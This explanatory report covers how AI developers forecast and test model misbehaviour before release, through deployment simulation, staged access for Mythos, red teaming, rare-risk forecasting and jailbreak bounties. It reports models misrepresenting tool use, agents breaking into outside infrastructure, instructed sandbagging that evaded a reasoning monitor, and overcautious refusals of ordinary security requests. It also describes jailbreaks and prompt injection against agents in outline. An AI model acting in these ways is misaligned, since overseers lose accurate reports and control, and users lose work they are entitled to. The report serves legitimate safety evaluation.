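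The researchers compared Deployment Simulation's predictions with those from OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among categories of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the content would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

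These percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Only four of the 13 concerned GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while the difficult prompts got two. When smaller changes are included, the scores across three new releases were closer, at 20 and 16 out of 27. The prompts also failed on extremism in every release, because no model gave an unsafe answer to them and the prompts therefore predicted no change. This is a weakness of tests made from past failures, which can no longer show whether models are getting better or worse once the models pass them.

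The simulation's forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be around 15 or 7. Some forecasts were closer. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 answers, the simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 207. An engineer who saw that predicted threefold rise before launch would have known that something had gone wrong.

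Other forecasts would have misled the same engineer. The simulation predicted that made-up facts would fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000, but they rose to 322. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but there were 35, about 21 times as many.

Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with a simple baseline, which assumed that each problem would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the measure the researchers had registered. Many frequencies hardly changed between the two models, which helped the baseline do surprisingly well. In the 11 categories where the frequency did change by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation came closer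 in 8. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, although they can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

The researchers registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered revised predictions on 20 April, after the release. They had still not seen the outcomes, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to them. But OpenAI did not have the revised predictions when it decided to launch.

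Simulating a release may reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release and had an automated system search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, the system found it. They conclude that the method would have caught the behaviour before launch. This is encouraging, but the test was done in hindsight and the finding is a single, fairly common behaviour.

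They also searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new misbehaviour and found none. They assumed the search would reliably recognise a new type only if it appeared at least 10 times, so their sample of about 700,000 answers let them rule out only types that occur more often than about 3 times in 100,000. If one sighting were enough, the same sample would have let them rule out types several times rarer.

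Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to recognise. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from ordinary test sets.

**Simulating use by staff.** An AI agent acts on files and computer systems as well as answering questions, so even the first stage of its rollout can do damage. OpenAI therefore used about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.4 to simulate how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. It could not safely run an untested model on live systems, so another AI model simulated the tools' responses.

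The made-up responses were easy to spot at first. An AI judge comparing a simulated session with a real one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing even one case. Such a failure might still be catastrophic, so OpenAI presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

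The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. A more capable model, a new tool or a major news event can change what they ask. And since the new model writes only one answer, the method doesn't show how that answer would affect the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns but found no meaningful improvement. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one. Still, one error looks troubling given the Adam Raine case. The simulation predicted that answers encouraging emotional reliance would fall slightly, to 10.6 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 32.1.

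Only the developer has the conversations, so an outside auditor cannot use them. Even OpenAI left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed it to use their data to improve its models. To test what an auditor could do with public data, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could get a rough warning from such forecasts but could not use them to check a company's precise claims.

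### Claude Mythos Preview and access by trust

Simulation or a small random trial would have done little about the problem Anthropic faced in early 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extremely good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

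The same skill can be used to repair a flaw or to break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out the company's solution on 7 April. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They would use it to find and repair flaws before criminals had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said it had no plans to make the model generally available.

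Anthropic staged the safeguards as well as the model. It planned to introduce and improve new ones with a less dangerous Claude Opus model before relying on them to protect the public from a model as capable as Mythos.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The company chose partners whose software was so widely used that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

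In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release. One week later, it said its own were strong enough and released Fable 5 to the public. Perhaps it completed the last tests in those few days, or had a higher standard in mind when it wrote the first statement. Either way, outsiders had little chance to examine the change before the launch, and a reported jailbreak led to the model's suspension within days.

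#### One model with two sets of permissions

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safety classifiers. When a Fable user asks about cybersecurity or most topics in biology and chemistry, the classifiers pass the request to the less capable Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells the user. They do the same if someone appears to be using Fable's answers to train a competing model. Members of Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity restrictions.

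This design lets Anthropic match permissions to a person's work. The company also planned to lift the biology restrictions for selected life scientists while keeping the cybersecurity ones, since a gene therapy researcher has no particular need for a hacking tool. The design also allows a much wider release than withholding the model would. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the switch to Opus.

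The remaining sessions are spread unevenly. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a security research team at IBM, complaining that Fable refused even to read blog posts loosely related to security. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

Splitting the release this way also leaves the dangerous ability in the public version. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the protections would slow attackers down but were unlikely to stop the most determined. An attacker who steals a trusted user's login can also get the restricted version, which runs without the classifiers.

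#### The case for giving defenders a head start

Researchers had argued for this general approach before Mythos existed. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) outlines a sample scheme with three levels of access. Makers of operating systems, security products and other widely used software would get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller trusted organisations would get partial access, and everyone else would get a version with safeguards against misuse. The first group can protect the most people, because one fix to an operating system reaches all its users. Its members are also more likely to have the expertise to use the model and the security to prevent its theft.

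The value of the head start depends on how many flaws the defenders repair before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have one within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release it without safeguards. The partners used their time to find the 10,000 flaws, but Anthropic also reported that verifying and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so that number probably makes the head start look more successful than it is. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic later announced $35 million in credits to help with this problem, for groups that help volunteers secure open-source software.

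#### The complaint of those left out

Organisations without access face the same attackers later, with less chance to prepare. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon soon gained access too, but a source told S&P Global that eurozone banks still had none on 8 May. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) names three Indian payment companies that asked to test their systems with the model.

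Anthropic could reasonably reply that these companies benefit indirectly. If a partner repairs a flaw in Linux or a web browser, the repair also protects banks in Frankfurt and Mumbai. But it doesn't fix flaws in software the companies wrote themselves, which is what the Indian companies wanted to examine.

Another worry is that when developers choose who gets a model, they also influence which security companies succeed. A company with access may build products that its competitors can't match, even if the developer chose its partners entirely on safety grounds. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and points out that selective access lets developers sell a dangerous capability while restricting it. OpenAI runs a similar system, with a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 for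 security researchers it has vetted.

Governments depend on these choices too, and they can lose access quickly. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly gained access in early June (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*). It lost that access within weeks, after a US government order of 12 June, while some early testers, such as Cisco, kept theirs (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). In September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, the first time the institute had missed such a round for an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

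In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model. This was partly to help testers speak candidly, since those chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. In April 2026, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing.

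For now, applicants go through Anthropic. Since October 2026, its *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic publishes the factors it considers, including an organisation's legal environment and whether the organisation mainly serves military or police customers. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the top level. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level, even though independent researchers also look for flaws in other organisations' software.

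## What does an internal red team find, and what does it miss?

A red team tries to cause faults on purpose, whereas a staged rollout depends on somebody running into them by chance. In an afternoon, a red team can find a fault that might take millions of ordinary conversations to appear. It may also spend time on failures that no user would ever meet.

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Some were bare models, and others were assistants, plugins or apps built around a model.

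### One exercise, step by step

Before launching a chatbot, a company may want to know how it treats people in distress. Microsoft's red team has tested this by having testers play users who, for example, have lost a loved one or talk about self-harm.

The red team first chooses which harms to look for. Microsoft's team defines categories of harmful content with the company's Office of Responsible AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from possible real-world damage and working backwards to how someone might cause it. The choice depends on what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may know too little about weapons to be worth testing on that subject, and a model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping with fiction.

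Internal red teams can miss harms that nobody chose to test for, and companies sometimes add a test only after a failure. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, OpenAI wrote a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, did so in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had picked the hardest tasks and switched off the usual safeguards, so the figure doesn't describe normal use.

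Next, the team writes a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how, through which weakness and with what result. That person need not be an attacker, and in this example is someone who wants help. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does, but most safety research assumes an attacker. OpenAI's launch-blocking tests had much the same gap when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

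Threat models for rare disasters involve a lot of guesswork. Google assessed weapons risks from Gemini 3 Pro using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain".

People then probe the system by hand. They hold long conversations, change the character they are playing and follow up on anything odd. Microsoft's testers have found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Testers miss problems when they are short of time and keep returning to methods that already work. Findings also get lost when a tester notices something wrong but can't name it, as may have happened when OpenAI overruled the GPT-4o testers.

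Red teams also use software to extend their manual testing. Microsoft's PyRIT, a free toolkit, can generate variations on a prompt, send them to the system and score the answers. Google constantly attacks Gemini with an automated system. Repeated runs also help show how likely a failure is, because a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. But automation tends to cover harms that someone has already described. If engineers train the scoring program on old offensive replies, it may not recognise a new kind.

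Red teaming requires someone to judge which answers count as failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AI graders work well for hate speech or explicit sexual content but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where Microsoft has called in specialists. For users in distress, the company was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable answers from risky ones. Without such guidelines, two graders can disagree about whether the same reply is a failure.

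The red team then reports its findings to the people responsible for the product. With an ordinary security flaw, the team can usually explain the cause, how to reproduce it and how serious it is. With a harmful chatbot answer, the team may not know why the model gave it or how often similar prompts will produce it, and people may disagree about whether it was harmful. A product manager trying to meet a launch date can easily give such a report low priority.

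At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to repair them. A product team may fix the example in the red team's report without fixing the underlying weakness.

A model may pass an old jailbreak test because its developer trained it on similar attacks, so a retest should go beyond the original prompts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and starting a new wave of attacks. To reduce the risk that training had covered the test, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an automated attacker that it had not used to produce training data.

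Finally, managers decide whether to launch. They may have to weigh a list of unfixed problems against good test scores, a marketing plan and a competitor's release date. Unless the company has set a limit in advance on the problems it will accept, they don't have to delay the launch for any particular finding.

### What Microsoft's testers found

Microsoft's five published case studies vary widely. In one, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused illegal requests in text, but its defences were much weaker when the same requests came through an image. In another, testers built a working demonstration of an automated phone scam, with a language model doing the talking.

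A third exercise found a security flaw in the software around the AI rather than in the AI itself. A service that processes video used an outdated component with a well-known type of flaw, and an attacker could have used a crafted video file to reach internal systems. A team that tested only the model would have missed this. Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network.

The case studies on distressed users and on an image generator involved no attacker. To look for gender bias in the image generator, testers wrote prompts describing people, such as a secretary and a boss, without mentioning their sex. They generated 50 pictures from each prompt and labelled them by hand. Repeating each prompt is important because a single picture of a male boss can't show whether the generator is biased.

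Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, in which developers run models through the same fixed set of questions. Benchmarks make models easy to compare but measure only harms that their designers already knew about. Red-teaming takes far more human effort but can find new harms, which later benchmarks may measure. Microsoft also found that some safety training carries over between languages. It did the later stages of training for its Phi-3.5 models only in English, but their refusals held up surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Those languages are all widely used, so the result may not extend to languages with little text online.

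Microsoft doesn't expect red teaming to remove every weakness. Its testers aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth, through repeated rounds of attack and repair. This makes sense for fraud, where attackers want a profit. It works less well for users in distress, who aren't attacking anything and aren't protected by making attacks more costly.

The report shows convincingly that a red team can find a variety of flaws. It doesn't give the number of flaws found, the share repaired or the number that reached users anyway, so it can't show how much safer the 100 products became.

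### From a few thousand tests to billions of uses

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding a prompt that causes a failure does not show how often the failure will happen. Difficult prompts are generally a poor guide to frequency. Williams and colleagues found that, for GPT-5.4, replayed conversations gave better estimates than difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories of forbidden content.

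A test that finds no failures can be just as misleading, because safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, proposed a way to extrapolate from small tests to deployment scale.

Researchers can estimate how likely a prompt is to produce a forbidden answer, rather than marking it as a pass or a fail. A model asked the same forbidden question 10,000 times may refuse 9,999 times and comply once. The prompt's "elicitation probability" is then 1 in 10,000. A prompt that has never caused a failure may still have a probability above zero, and some prompts are much closer to succeeding than others. For a specific answer, researchers can calculate the probability directly from the model without sampling thousands of replies.

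Most of the danger usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will probably contain worse ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. This is roughly the worst that a company should expect among *n* prompts. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows the rule

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

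They estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set. With base-10 logarithms, the left-hand side is roughly the number of zeros in the odds. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the number of zeros shrinks by a fixed proportion.

As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in 10^6 tries, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The company should then expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to succeed about once in 60 tries, even though it has probably never seen a prompt succeed in testing.

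Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using prompts written by an AI model. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all the combinations they tried, the figure was 72%. A forecast within a factor of 10 is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk.

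Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they give false reassurance. The forecasting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, so they didn't count answers that gave the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

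The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set. Going from 100,000 prompts to a billion would be another 10,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues think this requires only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. In one of their own experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further. The forecasts also depend on the test prompts resembling those the model will receive after release, but real attackers learn from each refusal and change what they try.

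*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a newer, more efficient way to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. It confirms that some answers too rare to appear in tests would still occur at the scale of a public service. But researchers have to build an unsafe version of the model first, so anyone who can only send the model messages can't use the method.

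All these methods assume that the model behaves in testing as it does elsewhere. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was trying to fail. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught it in fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, and it did not try to conceal anything when OpenAI merely mentioned the monitor. Still, OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch a model that chose to fail a test and hide it.

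### Is red-teaming security theatre?

In the best-known criticism, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six publicly reported exercises, five on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, and one held as a public event at the DEF CON hacker convention. They argue that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them much.

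They complain that most of the exercises had a goal as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. Companies hoped vague instructions would lead testers to explore widely, but testers with limited time often looked for the failures that were easiest to produce. Some of the early work on Bing Chat that Microsoft called red-teaming was closer to open-ended exploration of what the model could do. That may help explain why the chatbot was released while it still had trouble with long conversations.

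Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers and found a similar imbalance. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone wants to prevent, such as leaks of private data.

Reporting was also incomplete. Organisers published specific examples of bad behaviour from three of the six exercises, and released the full set of attacks, 38,961 in total, from only one of those three. No organiser gave the complete cost. Companies often left out details of their fixes, so outsiders could rarely tell whether the fixes had worked.

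Nor did the results bind anybody. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold a model.

A defender of red-teaming can answer some of this criticism. A team looking for unknown harms can't specify them all in advance, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that every exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Publishing working attacks would also help attackers, which is a good reason to keep the attacks secret but a poor reason to withhold the cost, the number of testers or a list of untested areas.

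Feffer and colleagues' finding that no model was withheld is weaker evidence than it looks. If the flaws could be fixed, it was reasonable for companies to fix them and launch. And if a company had quietly dropped a product after a bad red-team report, the public would probably never have learned of it, so the study could not have found the case. The more serious problem is that none of the companies in the sample seems to have announced beforehand what result would make it delay a launch.

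Feffer and colleagues drew up questions to answer before, during and after each exercise to make future exercises more useful. For example, a company should state which version it is testing, what level of risk it would accept, what resources the testers have and who is responsible for each fix.

### What the 2026 system cards disclose

OpenAI has since partly answered those questions. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards. Feffer and colleagues could not find this kind of consequence, although the break-in and the model's hacking ability prompted the delay at least as much as red-teaming did. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that can block even internal use of a new model.

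OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the model resisted 99.79% of automated attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public service. These tests are therefore a stricter test of the model than ordinary use, and they don't measure how often an attack would get through all the safeguards together.

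The chapter on robustness contains mostly percentages, with no figures for how many people took part or how many hours they worked. The UK's AI Security Institute had only "a limited amount of testing time" to study whether people can monitor Astra's reasoning, and could not complete its tests of the model acting as an agent. The card doesn't give the length of that time, so readers can't tell whether another week would have been enough.

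Anthropic reported that both staff and outsiders had red-teamed the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It said that, as part of this work, outsiders in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak within three days of the launch. Theirs seems to have been narrower than a universal one, so the bounty result may well have been accurate, but it did not mean that the safeguards would hold.

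When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it wrote that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reached findings "consistent with" Anthropic's own on the risk from automated AI research. This is more informative than naming a tester without giving a result, but it is still Anthropic's summary of METR's work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, and another on how the company rates the severity of jailbreaks. Google disclosed less in February, in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The card's internal safety results come from automated tests, not human evaluation or red-teaming, and Google reports them as increases or decreases, so readers can't tell how often the model fails.

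Companies still don't report red-team findings in a common form. Microsoft's testers listed the lack of standards as an open question in 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI was still working with other companies on a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. Google promised governments in 2024 that it would be open about its risk assessments, but in spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Fortune (2025) reported. Google said it had done the testing and that a report was "forthcoming".

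### Staff or outsiders?

Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of the experts surveyed, from AI laboratories, academia and civil society, agreed at least somewhat that leading laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. Staff and outsiders have different strengths, and outsiders also differ from one another.

| | Staff | Invited specialists | Contest entrants |
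|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How the company built the model and how earlier ones failed | A field such as medicine or national security | Varied, often a talent for getting past safeguards |
| Access | Potentially any version, with or without safeguards | Usually the hosted model, sometimes without safeguards | Usually the model with its safeguards |
| Independence | Low, since the developer employs them | Higher, but the developer usually chooses them | Higher, though developers may fund the prizes |
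| Right to publish | The developer decides | Depends on the contract | Depends on the rules of the contest |

Red-teamers with more access to a system tend to be less independent of the company. Staff can examine everything, but Feffer and colleagues suspect that employees may never recommend blocking a launch, because they share their employer's interests. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it but usually have no power to enforce the recommendation. Feffer and colleagues suggest mixed teams and a duty to disclose what the team recommended and how the company responded. Outside assessors working inside the laboratories are a more recent attempt at such a mixture.

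Researchers who test a model without the developer's invitation are independent of the developer, but they may not know which model they are testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 several independent organisations found they could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so a tester who didn't notice would have been scoring the wrong model.

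#### DEF CON, 2023

In 2023, AI companies and the White House backed a test at DEF CON in Las Vegas that was much more open than an internal red team. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Hugging Face and Stability AI agreed to provide models, according to *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023). Rumman Chowdhury, the lead coordinator, wanted thousands of people with different backgrounds and experiences to take part. She said that people at the time were finding flaws and posting them online, and that companies might fix a flaw if it was bad enough or the person who posted it was influential.

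The event offered more variety than a staff team could, but very little depth. Feffer and colleagues report that people at crowdsourced exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and that those at live events could complete only one. That is enough time to show that a chatbot stereotypes nurses, but probably not to discover how it behaves forty messages into a conversation about loneliness. Chowdhury planned to spend months after the event compiling a report on common flaws. At the time of Feffer and colleagues' comparison, DEF CON was one of the three exercises for which no specific examples were public.

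#### The Gray Swan Arena, 2026

Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs an ongoing version of the open contest. When it launched its online Arena in September 2024, entrants could jailbreak every company's models. The weakest took only minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled entrants could usually jailbreak them within about a day, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

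The company relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants now try to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents will read, such as a web page. They work in simulated environments, and Gray Swan watches for agents that try to escape. A person must direct each agent, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is banned.

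Gray Swan also turns the attacks into tests that developers can use later. For the Astra card, it tried 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 contests on OpenAI's models. An attacker given 15 attempts had an average 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Arena has done better than DEF CON in this respect, because outsiders can see how a later model performed against the entrants' attacks.

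The public Arena uses only models with safeguards. Gray Swan also runs private contests, some on models without safeguards, for vetted testers. These testers sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public learns least about the most in-depth tests.

Models have become harder to break, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The Arena's community has stayed at about 15,000, but he said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people involved. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

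## Do bounties for jailbreaks work, and on whose terms?

A bug bounty costs the company fairly little if nobody finds a flaw, unlike a contest such as the Gray Swan Arena. Software companies have long used bounties to find security flaws in their code. Jailbreaks are harder to define, grade and fix than most of those flaws, and AI companies still disagree about whether to pay for them.

### How a jailbreak bounty works

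A company first decides which jailbreaks it will pay for. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is for universal jailbreaks in one domain, biological threats. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in the domain, so a method that gets an answer to only one question doesn't qualify. Neither does one that only makes Claude swear, since that is outside the domain.

People then apply to take part. Anthropic uses HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, to invite those it accepts, and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). It gives them free access to its most advanced model with the classifiers that protect the public version. It also gives them a confidential set of harmful questions to use as the test.

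The test for winning a jailbreak bounty can be strict. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a participant could win $25,000 by finding a single prompt that made the model answer all five of the program's questions, each in a new conversation, without triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success.

The developer then grades the answers. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to score how detailed and accurate they are. It pays up to $35,000 on a sliding scale, and only for new methods. In its separate bounty for security flaws, Anthropic rewards the first report that its engineers can reproduce, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. That rule is presumably harder to apply to jailbreaks, because two prompts that look different may exploit the same weakness.

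Finally, the developer tries to block the method, for example by retraining a classifier. In its security rules, Anthropic promises to reply within three business days and make repairs "to the extent feasible", but it promises neither in the published terms of its jailbreak bounty. Participants may say that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed.

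### Which developers pay for jailbreaks?

OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. It paid for security flaws but asked people to report problems with the model's behaviour through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that these problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This fairly describes why jailbreaks are hard to fix, but it is a weaker reason not to pay for them, since a developer can use a jailbreak to improve a classifier even if it can't remove the weakness from the model.

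In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a new bounty, in addition to the invitation-only one the company already ran for safety problems in its public models. Participants would attack safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, so the company could still change them before relying on them. Anthropic ran a similar programme in May 2025 for an updated set of classifiers.

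OpenAI began paying for some jailbreaks that summer, through private campaigns on biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its test questions, or $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The company repeated the offer in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the campaigns into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward.

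The public still has no general way to earn money from an OpenAI jailbreak. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty that anyone can apply to join (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. The program covers harm done by AI agents, such as when an attacker's text hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak their data. To qualify, the attack has to work at least half the time. The journalist Tom Quinn reported a maximum reward of $7,500.

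| Date | Bounty | Jailbreaks | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | OpenAI, security | Excluded | $20,000 |
| August 2024 | Anthropic, unreleased safeguards | Universal only, by invitation | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, updated classifiers | Universal only, by invitation | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Universal, by invitation | $25,000 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, safety | Excluded, with exceptions | $7,500 |
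| July 2026 | OpenAI, biology | Universal, by invitation | $50,000 |

OpenAI pays far more for security flaws than for jailbreaks. It raised its rewards for security flaws in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. That is more than three times the reward for a universal jailbreak on biological weapons. OpenAI may have good reasons for the difference, since one security flaw could expose the data of a very large number of users. But someone who can find both has a financial reason to look for security flaws.

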